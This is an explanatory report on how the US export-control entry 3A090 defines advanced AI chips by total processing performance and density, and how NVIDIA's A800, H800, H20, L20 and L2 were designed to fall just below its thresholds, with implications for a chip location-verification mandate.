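# How export-control chip definitions determine which vendors a governance mandate reaches

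## What a chip definition does and the measures it uses

American export law defines advanced AI chips mainly by how fast they can calculate. The definition is in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, a list of goods, software and technology that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, maintains under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS wrote the entry in October 2022 to specify which chips need a license for export to China and certain other countries. Members of Congress who want to require security features on AI chips now also use 3A090 in most of their proposals to identify the chips covered. If Congress requires location verification for AI chips, which companies must comply will therefore depend largely on a definition that BIS wrote for export licensing.

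A chip with location verification can supply evidence of where it is. For instance, it can answer timed messages from servers at known sites, and a quick reply cannot have come from far away. This is meant to let the seller or BIS notice when a chip sold to a buyer in one country is in another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that such features often come up alongside export law because the controls on 3A090 chips depend on someone being able to detect diversion through third countries but provide no means of doing so. A legal duty to build in such a feature is a governance mandate, and the chips that meet its definition are its covered chips.

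### Control numbers and licenses

Entry 3A090 is named after its five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment and components (as opposed to software or technology), and 090 for the entry itself. Paragraphs 3A090.a and 3A090.b describe processors at a higher and a lower level of performance, and 3A090.c describes high-bandwidth memory. A product that falls under the regulations but fits no entry is labeled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license.

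The vendor, rather than a government official, usually makes the first determination of a chip's classification, although it has the most to lose if the chip is covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Classify your item*, a guidance page for exporters, offers three ways to find an item's export control classification number (ECCN): ask the manufacturer, work it out from the control list, or request an official classification from BIS. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its staff to start with the vendor's sales department, because the vendor typically knows most about the item. A mandate that refers to ECCN 3A090 therefore relies, at least initially, on each vendor's reading of its own product. The entry depends mostly on numbers that vendors publish, which makes that reading less arbitrary.

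A classification number does not by itself prohibit an export. Exporters read it together with the destination, the buyer and the intended use, and if the combination triggers a license requirement, they must get approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before shipping. In January 2025, BIS published a license requirement for 3A090.a chips going anywhere in the world. BIS never enforced that rule, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) withdrew the worldwide requirement in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the November rule restored the earlier requirements for three groups of countries, including a group under a US arms embargo that contains China. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with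 an exclusion for certain American-headquartered customers there. Changing the destinations does not by itself change which chips 3A090 covers, so a bill can borrow the entry's description of the chips without adopting the destination rules.

### When the EAR applies to a chip

3A090 can apply to a chip only if the chip is "subject to the EAR", the regulations' term for items under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security. *Part 734* lists several ways a chip can meet that condition. Anything physically in the United States qualifies, including foreign goods in transit, and so does anything of US origin wherever it is. A foreign-made product qualifies if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. For some products, any amount is enough. Foreign direct product rules also cover goods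 made abroad with American technology.

The rule for advanced computing matters most here, and an example shows how it works. Suppose a European company designs an accelerator and a foundry in Asia manufactures it. The chip contains no American parts and never touches American soil. It is nevertheless subject to the EAR if two things are true:

- The chip is a direct product of specified technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, or it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is a direct product of specified US-origin technology or software.
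- The finished chip fits 3A090, or one of a short list of related entries.

When both conditions are met, the rule applies to shipments anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this scope in November 2026 when it dropped the worldwide license requirement. The European company's chip may therefore be under American jurisdiction even if a particular sale needs no license.

Because of the second condition, 3A090 helps determine whether the EAR covers a foreign-made chip at all, as well as how the chip is classified. A designer who keeps such a chip below the thresholds avoids 3A090 and may take the chip out of the EAR altogether, unless it fits a related entry, contains enough American content or falls under another rule aimed at particular buyers or countries.

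BIS has no jurisdiction over a chip if the plant that makes it does not depend on American tools or software, the design draws on no American technology, the chip contains no controlled American content, and nobody brings it into the United States. Part 734 describes such items as "not affected by these regulations". This would be true even if the chip had ten times the performance of anything NVIDIA sells, because the thresholds only describe an item and do not create authority over it. A governance mandate that works through export licensing has the same limit. Even where BIS has jurisdiction, the mandate may not be effective in practice, since a manufacturer that already disregards BIS is unlikely to add a location feature just because an American statute requires one.

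### What is inside an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip that speeds up one kind of work, here the arithmetic of AI models. Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers), and graphics processing units (GPUs) turned out to be good at it because they perform many small calculations at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces the hardware behind this. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate operation, in which a circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 such steps. In 2017 NVIDIA introduced specialized circuits called Tensor Cores, and a single first-generation core completed all 64 steps in one clock cycle.

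Speed also depends on how many binary digits (bits) the chip uses for each number. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits. AI models can work with much less precision, and chip designers have moved from 32 bits to 16 and 8, with NVIDIA adding support for 6-bit and 4-bit formats in 2024. Shorter numbers need less memory and smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second. On the H100, the data center GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the rate, according to NVIDIA's technical description of the chip.

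The circuits sit on a die, a rectangular piece of silicon. Manufacturing equipment limits how large one die can be, and NVIDIA's more recent data center GPUs join two dies in one package. Memory chips sit around the die. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between these chips and the processor. Interconnect links one accelerator to another, which matters when a model is too large for a single chip.

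These parts improve at different rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of NVIDIA's data center GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. As a result, a fast processor often waits for data. According to NVIDIA's published specifications, the main version of the H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory and exchanges 900 billion bytes per second with other GPUs. At its full 16-bit rate, it could perform about 295 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so a program that needs fewer operations per byte leaves part of the chip idle.

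### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS uses two measures of a processor in 3A090.a and 3A090.b. The technical notes to the entry, which appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), define them as follows:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**, added up over all processing units on the chip

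**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters**

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. The factor of two is there because the industry counts one multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The teraflops on a datasheet (trillions of floating-point operations per second) normally include this doubling already, so they only need to be multiplied by the bit length. Doubling them again would give twice the correct TPP.

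Multiplying by bit length puts different formats on a common scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. The bit length used is that of the longer input to the multiplication, so a chip that multiplies 4-bit numbers by 16-bit numbers counts at 16 bits. The format of the running total doesn't matter. An 8-bit multiplication on the H100 still counts as 8-bit even when the chip accumulates the results in 32 bits. If a chip supports several formats, the one with the highest TPP determines its classification, so a vendor cannot choose a slower format to stay below a threshold.

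Many datasheets list two speeds, dense and sparse. On NVIDIA's chips, the nominal sparse rate is double the dense rate because the hardware can skip zeros in matrices where at least two of every four neighboring values are zero. BIS counts only the dense rate. It uses the highest peak rate that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, even if no customer achieves it, so time lost waiting for memory does not lower a chip's TPP.

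The denominator of performance density is the combined area of every logic die in the product made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced processes. Memory chips do not count. Logic dies from older processes with flat transistors do not count either, so a designer cannot lower the ratio by adding a large piece of cheap, outdated silicon.

Memory bandwidth and interconnect speed appear in neither formula.

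### The calculation for NVIDIA's H100

NVIDIA lists the main version of the H100 at 1,979 teraflops for 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, which documents the chip for users of its computing cluster, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that values without sparsity are half as large. The dense figure, which excludes sparsity, is therefore 989.5 teraflops. The 8-bit figure should also be halved, but not the 32-bit and 64-bit figures below, which have no asterisk.

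| Format | Listed teraflops | Dense teraflops | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit (Tensor Cores) | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| 32-bit (ordinary cores) | 67 | 67 | 32 | 2,144 |
| 16-bit (Tensor Cores) | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 8-bit (Tensor Cores) | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

A chip's TPP is the highest value at any bit length, which is about 15,800 for the H100. The 16-bit and 8-bit rates give the same result because the rate doubles when the bit length halves. Overlooking the asterisk would give 31,664 instead.

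HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured* reports NVIDIA's figure of 814 square millimeters for the die area, and an outside analyst's estimate of about 823 from a photograph. Dividing the H100's TPP of 15,832 by 814 gives a performance density of 19.4, and the larger area gives 19.2. The whole die counts because NVIDIA has it made in a process with non-planar transistors. The difference between the two figures doesn't affect the H100's tier, because any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more belongs to the higher tier, 3A090.a, whatever its density, and the H100 has more than three times that. Below 4,800, the tier also depends on density. For a chip close to a density threshold, a one percent difference in die area could decide the classification, and the vendor knows the area better than anyone else.

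The name H100 also covers more than one product. The version on a standard expansion card has a 16-bit rate of about 756 teraflops without sparsity, which gives a TPP of roughly 12,100. Classification depends on the performance of the product as sold, so a vendor can make chips from one design that fall on different sides of a threshold.

BIS has also begun to use TPP for whole facilities. Its November 2026 rule on remote access sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s, for the computing power a data center supplies to certain customers.

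### Two kinds of coverage error

Entry 3A090 covers integrated circuits with one or more digital processing units and names no companies. BIS's examples include GPUs, vision processors, text processors and chips built for a single application. A mandate based on the entry applies to a vendor, whatever its size or line of business, when one of its products meets the entry's numerical thresholds and no exclusion applies.

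A chip definition can miss chips that matter or cover chips that don't. For location verification, a chip matters if diverted shipments of it would give a buyer the AI computing power that export controls are meant to deny. Covering other chips makes their vendors pay for a feature that protects little. Lowering the TPP threshold covers more of the chips a smuggler might want, but also more that no smuggler would want.

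Some errors do not depend on where the threshold is set. A chip with modest arithmetic and very fast memory may run AI models well, but TPP does not count memory speed. TPP is also calculated for one chip at a time. Eleven chips, each with a TPP of 1,500, together have more raw arithmetic capacity than one H100, but none is a 3A090 processor because the entry's lowest threshold is 1,600. Whether the eleven could replace the H100 depends heavily on how quickly they exchange data, which the formula also leaves out. A chip outside BIS's jurisdiction is missed at any threshold.

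The two errors harm different parties. When the definition misses a chip it should cover, the law does less for security, and the chip's vendor benefits because a buyer who dislikes location checks has a reason to prefer the exempt product. Covering a chip that should be exempt costs its vendor money, and the burden is heaviest for a small company. NVIDIA can spread the engineering cost of a location feature across a whole family of data center GPUs, while a firm with a single covered chip has to recover it from that chip alone.

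## The October 2022 test of computing power plus interconnect speed

American export law classified computers by calculating speed long before it covered AI chips. For more than a decade the measure was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The main national security limit rose several times as ordinary computers became faster, including from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998.

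The formula was still flawed after the limit was raised. CTP counted operations on short numbers, which cheap microprocessors could by then do quickly for multimedia software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) found that this overstated their value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. CTP also underrated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and mattered more for national security. An off-the-shelf system could therefore score as high as a much more sensitive one.

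In April 2006 BIS replaced CTP with a formula called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, had agreed on the formula the previous December. APP counts only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. It multiplies each processor's rate, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind, then adds up the results across the computer to give a total in weighted teraflops (WT).

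BIS set the limit at 0.75 WT, partly because China had already built fast clusters from ordinary parts. That limit also became outdated quickly. Chip makers expected that by the end of 2007 a single dual-core processor could reach 0.0384 WT, so twenty of them would exceed the limit. By the time companies commented on the October 2022 chip rule, the limit was 29 WT and about to become 70, according to a comment that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) published with its reply.

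APP still applies to whole computers, but it is a poor measure of an AI chip because it counts 64-bit operations and ignores arithmetic on shorter numbers. The H100 performs 8-bit operations about thirty times as fast as 64-bit ones. For 3A090, BIS needed a measure that counted operations on shorter numbers and applied to a single chip.

BIS made interconnect speed half of the 2022 test, returning to an idea that the government had rejected in 2006. That year, officials looked at formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth, but decided that every alternative they considered either raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from vendors.

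### The two conditions in the first 3A090

BIS released the rule on October 7, 2022, and the new entry took effect two weeks later. As the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote it, 3A090.a covered a chip only if the chip met both of these conditions:

- **Processing:** the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.
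- **Interconnect:** the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions and all inputs and outputs.

BIS called the processing figure "bits x TOPS". CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes the later TPP measure as extremely similar, so the 2022 threshold is in effect a TPP of 4,800. The 2022 wording was less exact than TPP's, and set the bit length by the longest input *or output* of an operation. Under a literal reading, a chip that did 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and wrote 32-bit results would score 19,200, not the 4,800 in BIS's own example. Companies also complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". BIS accepted that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it with TPP in 2023.

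The interconnect condition excluded traffic between a processor and its working memory. Without that exclusion, the speed of the H100's memory connection would have been more than five times the limit. The condition also covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed speed, so a vendor could not avoid it with a software setting that a customer could reverse.

A chip that missed either condition usually fell under 3A991.p, a much milder entry that covered any chip with a speed of 8 trillion operations per second *or* a transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second. This entry required a license for destinations such as Iran, Syria and North Korea, but not for an ordinary commercial sale to China.

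### Why the test had two parts

BIS justified controlling advanced chips in general by writing that China was using them, and the supercomputers built from them, to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Its discussion of the chip controls did not explain why a chip had to meet both the computing power and interconnect speed conditions.

BIS probably included interconnect speed in the test because it was most worried about large clusters, in which many chips train one model together and must keep exchanging results. Fortune (2023) reported that the White House targeted fast chip-to-chip links because they make chips especially suitable for networking in data centers. The same rule also restricted exports for use in Chinese supercomputers, which fits this explanation.

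The interconnect condition also kept the entry narrow. A gaming card without fast links to other cards stayed outside it, however quickly it could calculate. BIS thus reduced the risk of covering consumer products but accepted a greater risk of missing chips that could train AI models.

The October thresholds seem to be based on one product, NVIDIA's A100. On August 26, 2022, six weeks before the rule, the government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to send the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* reproduces the company's disclosure to investors. The requirement also covered any future NVIDIA chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip speed were both roughly equal to or greater than the A100's. NVIDIA's specifications list the A100 at 312 teraflops at 16 bits without sparsity,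 which is a TPP of 4,992, with a 600-gigabyte-per-second link. The October thresholds were just below the A100's processing performance and equal to its link speed.

### How the A800 and H800 escaped the test

When a definition requires two conditions, a vendor can take a product outside it by changing only one, and will normally choose the change that affects its customers least. The A100 was so close to both limits that NVIDIA could have taken it outside the definition by cutting its processing speed by about 4 percent. For the main version of the H100, the cut would have been about 70 percent. Slowing the interconnect took both chips outside the definition without reducing their processing speed.

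NVIDIA had a strong commercial reason to find such a change. According to Fortune, it told investors in August 2022 that the new license requirement put at risk about $400 million in quarterly sales it had expected from China.

NVIDIA responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for Chinese customers. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune gave its interconnect speed as 400 gigabytes per second, down from 600. NVIDIA told Reuters that the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", which matches the wording of the regulation. It also said that production had begun in the third quarter, so it may have started work on the chip before BIS published the October rule, since the August notice already had the same two-part structure.

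The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023. Data Center Dynamics, citing Reuters, reported that NVIDIA had cut the link speed by about half, to around 300 gigabytes per second. TechPowerUp compared this with the expansion-card version of the H100, which has a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. The main H100 runs at 900, so its link speed had to fall by more than a third for the chip to fall outside the entry. NVIDIA declined to list the exact differences at the time, so the H800's TPP in the table assumes that its processing speed was unchanged.

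| Chip | TPP | Chip-to-chip link (gigabytes per second) | Covered by 3A090 in October 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100, main version | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| H100, expansion card | about 12,100 | 600 | Yes |
| H800 | about 12,100 to 15,800, depending on version | about 300 reported | No |

The H800 shows the test's weakness most clearly. It had at least two and a half times BIS's threshold for processing power, but 3A090 did not cover it. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* pointed out that the 2022 restrictions never limited the performance of the processors Chinese companies could buy. A chip ten times as fast would also have been exempt if its interconnect were slow enough.

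Fierce Sensors' *Biden rules would hurt advanced chip sales to China by Nvidia, others* reported that Intel, like NVIDIA but to a lesser extent, made chips for China with limited interconnect bandwidth. Tom's Hardware identified the Intel chip as a version of the company's Gaudi 2 accelerator.

A governance mandate based on the 2022 entry would have had the same gap. If Congress had required location verification for every 3A090 chip, NVIDIA would have had to add it to the A100 and H100 but not to the A800 and H800, the versions it made for China, the country that most concerned BIS. The mandate could also have covered one vendor's slower chip with fast links while exempting a competitor's faster chip with slower links.

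### The effect on training

How much the slower link mattered depends on how long a chip spends waiting for data from other chips. Suppose that share of the training time is *f* on the original chip, and that the old link is *r* times as fast as the new one. If nothing else changes, the total training time is multiplied by:

**1 + f × (r − 1)**

For the A800, *r* is 600 ÷ 400, or 1.5. A job that spends 10 percent of its time waiting for the link would take 5 percent longer, and one that spends 40 percent waiting would take 20 percent longer. For the reported H800, compared with the expansion-card H100, *r* is 2, and the same jobs would take 10 and 40 percent longer. A job that fits on one chip would not slow down. Programmers can reduce the slowdown by having a chip calculate while data is in transit, since only the time it spends idle counts toward *f*.

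These figures are illustrations. Press coverage at the time described the direction of the effect but did not measure it. Tom's Hardware wrote that slower transfers significantly reduce performance and lengthen training, and TechPowerUp expected the added delay to hamper large models. In its 2023 rule, however, BIS wrote that certain chips outside the original controls could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It did not publish a benchmark or name the chips in that passage, but CSET links the finding to the products that NVIDIA and other designers had made to stay below the thresholds.

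Later experience in China supports BIS's view. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In January 2025 it released R1, a model built on V3. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that R1 had cemented DeepSeek's reputation as China's top frontier AI lab. This shows that the reduced link did not stop a capable team from training a leading model, though not how much faster the same work would have gone on H100s.

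### Use in China and the end of the interconnect test

Chinese companies adopted both chips. Soon after the A800 appeared, Reuters found at least two major Chinese server makers listing products with it on their websites. One of them had previously advertised the same product with the A100. NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters in 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies, were using the H800.

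The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the interconnect condition a year after introducing it. BIS attributed the decision to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security in its press release of October 17, 2023, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. Export Compliance Daily quoted a senior official who said the updates were "really focused" on closing loopholes, along with new technical developments and monitoring of the 2022 rule. Another official told Reuters the change would halt sales of the A800 and H800 to China.

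A commenter had asked BIS how to calculate the aggregate transfer rate. Similar problems of definition had discouraged officials from using such measures in 2006. In the 2023 rule, BIS replied that it was keeping the parameter in the revised entry, but the new text of 3A090 does not contain it, and the press release confirms its removal.

Removing the interconnect condition was enough to cover the A800 and H800, because both already had a TPP above 4,800. BIS also added performance density to the entry to address a different workaround, in which a buyer would combine a larger number of smaller data center chips, each below the processing threshold, to get the same computing power.

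## The October 2023 thresholds and the chips designed to fall below them

The definition that BIS published in October 2023 classifies a processor by its TPP and its performance density together. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 text, which took effect on November 17 of that year, a chip belongs to the higher tier, 3A090.a, if it has either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

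It belongs to the lower tier, 3A090.b, if it has either:

- a TPP of 2,400 or more but less than 4,800, and a performance density of 1.6 or more but less than 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a performance density of 3.2 or more but less than 5.92.

Unlike the 2022 test, this one covers a chip that meets any single condition, so a designer has to stay clear of all four.

| TPP | Outside both tiers | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
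|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any density | Never | Never |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Density below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | Never | See below | Any density |

On a graph with TPP on the horizontal axis and density on the vertical axis, the uncovered area looks like a staircase going down to the right. Below a TPP of 1,600, it has no upper limit on density. The limit is 3.2 between 1,600 and 2,400, and 1.6 between 2,400 and 4,800, where the uncovered area ends.

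In the last row of the table, the second condition for 3A090.b has no upper limit on TPP, so a chip with a TPP of 10,000 and a density of 4 meets the description of both tiers. The most important practical difference between the tiers is the license exception BIS created for the lower one, and there the higher tier prevails because BIS excluded every data center chip that meets 3A090.a.

BIS meant 3A090.a for the most powerful data center chips. It described 3A090.b chips as less powerful but still usable for training large AI systems "by a sufficiently well-resourced actor". Exporters could send 3A090.b chips to China without a license if they notified BIS first and it did not object. Neither tier covers a chip that is not sold for data centers and has a TPP below 4,800, so the calculations in this section assume a data center product.

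These numbers have lasted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated them in the full text of the entry it published in February 2025. Neither the BIS summary of its November 2026 rule nor the list of changes Morrison Foerster drew up for clients mentions a new performance threshold.

### Why density stops a vendor from dividing a chip

If BIS had kept only the TPP limit of 4,800, a vendor could have avoided it by dividing a large design into smaller chips. For example, if NVIDIA had split the H100 into four equal chips, each would have had a TPP of about 3,958, and a buyer could have bought all four to get the same total TPP as one H100.

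Dividing an H100 into quarters would not change its density, because the TPP and the area shrink in proportion. Each quarter would still have a density of 19.4, more than three times the 5.92 threshold that puts a chip of that size in the higher tier.

The density test does not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. If the H100 were divided into ten chips of about 81 square millimeters, each would have a TPP of 1,583, and the entry would cover none of them. The buyer would get the H100's arithmetic from the same amount of silicon, but would also need ten packages, ten sets of memory and fast links between them. Engineering, not the regulation, imposes those requirements. According to Ansari, export controls assume but do not provide the ability to stop restricted buyers from aggregating weaker chips. The density test narrows that gap without closing it, since the definition does not limit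 how many exempt chips a buyer may connect.

BIS does not explain in its discussion of the thresholds why it chose a performance density of 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 has that density if its die measures 811 square millimeters, close to the H100's 814. BIS may therefore have calculated the density of a full-sized die at the old processing limit and applied it to smaller chips, though the match could be a coincidence.

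Moving a design to a newer manufacturing process shrinks its circuits, which raises the chip's performance density even if its TPP stays the same. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a 700-square-millimeter die has a density of 2.9 and falls outside 3A090. On a 500-square-millimeter die it would fall under 3A090.b, and on a 330-square-millimeter die under 3A090.a, the same tier as the H100. BIS expected something like this. It exempted only products not sold for data centers, explaining that the new thresholds would otherwise "increasingly control" them over time.

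Under a governance mandate built on the entry, two companies could sell equally fast chips, and only the one with the more efficient design would have to add location verification. There is a security argument for this difference, because efficient chips need less silicon for the same arithmetic and so make better building blocks for a cluster. But the mandate would cover a small firm whose main selling point is efficiency at a lower chip speed than it would cover less efficient competitors.

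### How much silicon it takes to stay outside

To keep a chip outside the entry, a designer can find the smallest permissible area by dividing the chip's TPP by the density ceiling at that TPP.

| TPP of the chip | Density must be below | Logic area needed (square millimeters) |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 1,600 | No limit | No minimum |
| 1,600 | 3.2 | More than 500 |
| Just under 2,400 | 3.2 | About 750 |
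| 2,400 | 1.6 | More than 1,500 |
| Just under 4,800 | 1.6 | About 3,000 |
| 4,800 or more | Not possible | Not possible |

An H100 gets a TPP of 2,400 from about 123 square millimeters of its die. A chip that stays outside the entry needs six times as much silicon to reach almost the same TPP. Wafers have a fixed size, so a larger die means fewer chips per wafer, and each chip is more likely to contain a defect. A vendor that already planned to switch off part of the die can recover some of that loss by switching off the faulty part.

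The die area required for exemption doubles at a TPP of 2,400, so vendors have little reason to design chips just above that figure. One die the size of the H100's is large enough to exempt a chip with a TPP just under 2,400. Two such dies in one package raise the highest exempt TPP only to about 2,600, a gain of 9 percent for twice the silicon. Three dies allow about 3,900, and four are needed to approach 4,800. A vendor would do far better to sell two single-die chips, each just under 2,400, because the entry covers neither chip and their combined TPP is almost 4,800.

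The thresholds therefore favor two kinds of exempt product, both of which NVIDIA made: a large die held just under 2,400 and a small, efficient one held just under 1,600.

### Several dies in one package

Modern accelerators often combine several dies, and the technical notes to 3A090 require adding up the TPP and area of all of them. Suppose a vendor splits a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 800 square millimeters into two halves and joins them in one package. Each half alone would have a TPP of 2,000, but the package still has a TPP of 4,000 and a density of 5, so it remains a 3A090.b chip.

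Some designs put input and output circuits on their own logic dies, separate from the dies that do matrix arithmetic. The notes do not distinguish dies by function, so the input and output dies appear to count toward the area if they are made with non-planar transistors. A product with a TPP of 2,800 and 800 square millimeters of arithmetic dies has a density of 3.5, which makes it a 3A090.b chip. Adding 1,000 square millimeters of non-planar input and output dies lowers the density to 1.56, just outside the entry. If the vendor makes the extra dies in an older planar process, they do not count, and the density stays at 3.5.

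Because the rule excludes planar silicon from the applicable area, a vendor can pad a chip only with modern silicon, which is expensive and uses the same scarce production capacity as the accelerators. A processor made entirely with planar transistors has an applicable area of zero, and the note does not define its density in that case. Such a chip would still be subject to the limit of 4,800, which does not depend on area.

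The notes also count the whole area of a die, including circuits that do not work. A vendor can therefore take a large chip it already makes, disable most of the arithmetic units, and still count the die's full area. This takes much less time than designing a new die.

### The H20

*Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), a report for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, appeared on November 9, 2023, eight days before the new thresholds took effect. It described three NVIDIA chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. NVIDIA already had samples and planned to start mass production within a month. Tom's Hardware called them the company's second round of chips built to comply with the controls, after the A800 and H800.

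The H20 uses the same die as the H100. Wccftech, a hardware news site, listed it with 296 teraflops of computing power, 96 gigabytes of memory and a performance density of 2.9, against 19.4 for the H100. To check the density, treat the 296 teraflops as the chip's dense 8-bit rate:

- TPP: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- Performance density: 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

The chip's TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400, so the density limit is 3.2. Its density is about 9 percent below that limit, so it falls outside both tiers.

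Wccftech instead described the figures as 16-bit rates with sparsity. The TPP would still be 2,368, because the dense rate would be half of 296, or 148 teraflops, and 148 × 16 is 2,368. If 296 teraflops were a dense 16-bit rate, the TPP would be 4,736 and the density 5.8, which would put the chip in 3A090.b.

NVIDIA kept or improved nearly everything the new definition did not count. The H20's memory delivers 4.0 trillion bytes per second, about a fifth more than the main H100's. Its link to other GPUs runs at 900 gigabytes per second, according to Guru3D, compared with 400 for the A800. After BIS stopped measuring link speed, NVIDIA restored it and cut arithmetic speed instead.

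### The L20 and L2

The other two chips are expansion cards based on smaller dies. Guru3D reported that the L20 uses the AD102 die, has 48 gigabytes of memory, and had been adjusted by NVIDIA to fit the TPP limit of 4,800. But that limit cannot have been the deciding one, because the AD102 measures about 609 square millimeters, and a TPP just under 4,800 on a die that size would give a density of 7.9, which falls in the higher tier. To stay outside the entry, an AD102 chip needs a TPP below about 1,950.

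The specifications that circulated in November 2023 listed a dense 8-bit rate of about 239 teraflops for the L20, or a TPP of 1,912, and about 193 teraflops for the L2, which Guru3D expected to use the smaller AD104 die.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (square millimeters) | Density | Closest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400, about 1 percent away |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2, about 2 percent away |
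| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600, about 3.5 percent away |

Each chip falls just below a different limit. The L2 depends most clearly on the 1,600 floor. With 4 percent more speed, it would have been in 3A090.b, because its density of 5.2 is far above the 3.2 threshold that would then apply. SemiAnalysis, quoted by Fierce Electronics, wrote that NVIDIA was "perfectly straddling the line". NVIDIA declined to comment on the report, and Guru3D considered the specifications plausible but unconfirmed at the time. Del Sozzo and colleagues later listed the same three chips as the fastest data center GPUs that NVIDIA could export under the thresholds.

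Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the H20 had reached China by early 2024, and at least one retailer was listing the L20 and L2. AMD also developed a reduced-performance accelerator, the MI308, for Chinese customers.

### What the redesign cost in performance

Unlike the A800 and H800, the H20 lost most of its arithmetic performance. Its TPP is 15 percent of the H100's and, depending on the version, 15 to 20 percent of that of the H800 it replaced. It is less than half that of the A100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020.

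Much of the training of large models is limited by arithmetic speed, and for such work a buyer needs about 6.7 H20s to match the peak rate of one H100. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market* relayed a Reuters report that each H20 was priced at $12,000 to $15,000. At that price, 6.7 of them would cost about $80,000 to $100,000, before the extra servers, electricity and networking. People in the Chinese distribution business told Reuters that Huawei's Ascend 910B, which sold for about $16,900, was slightly better than the H20 in some areas. The new thresholds had brought the best chip NVIDIA could legally sell in China down to roughly the level of a Chinese competitor's.

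Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300, the fastest NVIDIA GPU available in the United States in 2025, with the fastest one that NVIDIA could export without meeting the definition. The B300 had 3.54 times the TPP of the best exportable chip under the 2022 test, and 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the best exportable chip under the later thresholds. The difference in TPP per dollar between the B300 and the H20 was smaller, at 5.16 times, because the H20 is much cheaper.

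The gap fell back to 3.54 times after the US government agreed in December 2025 to let NVIDIA sell the H200, a close relative of the H100, to approved customers abroad. BIS did not have to change the definition, because the decision affected only who may receive the H200, which is still a 3A090.a chip. A law that required location verification on 3A090 chips would therefore apply to an H200 sold to China with the government's approval, but not to an H20.

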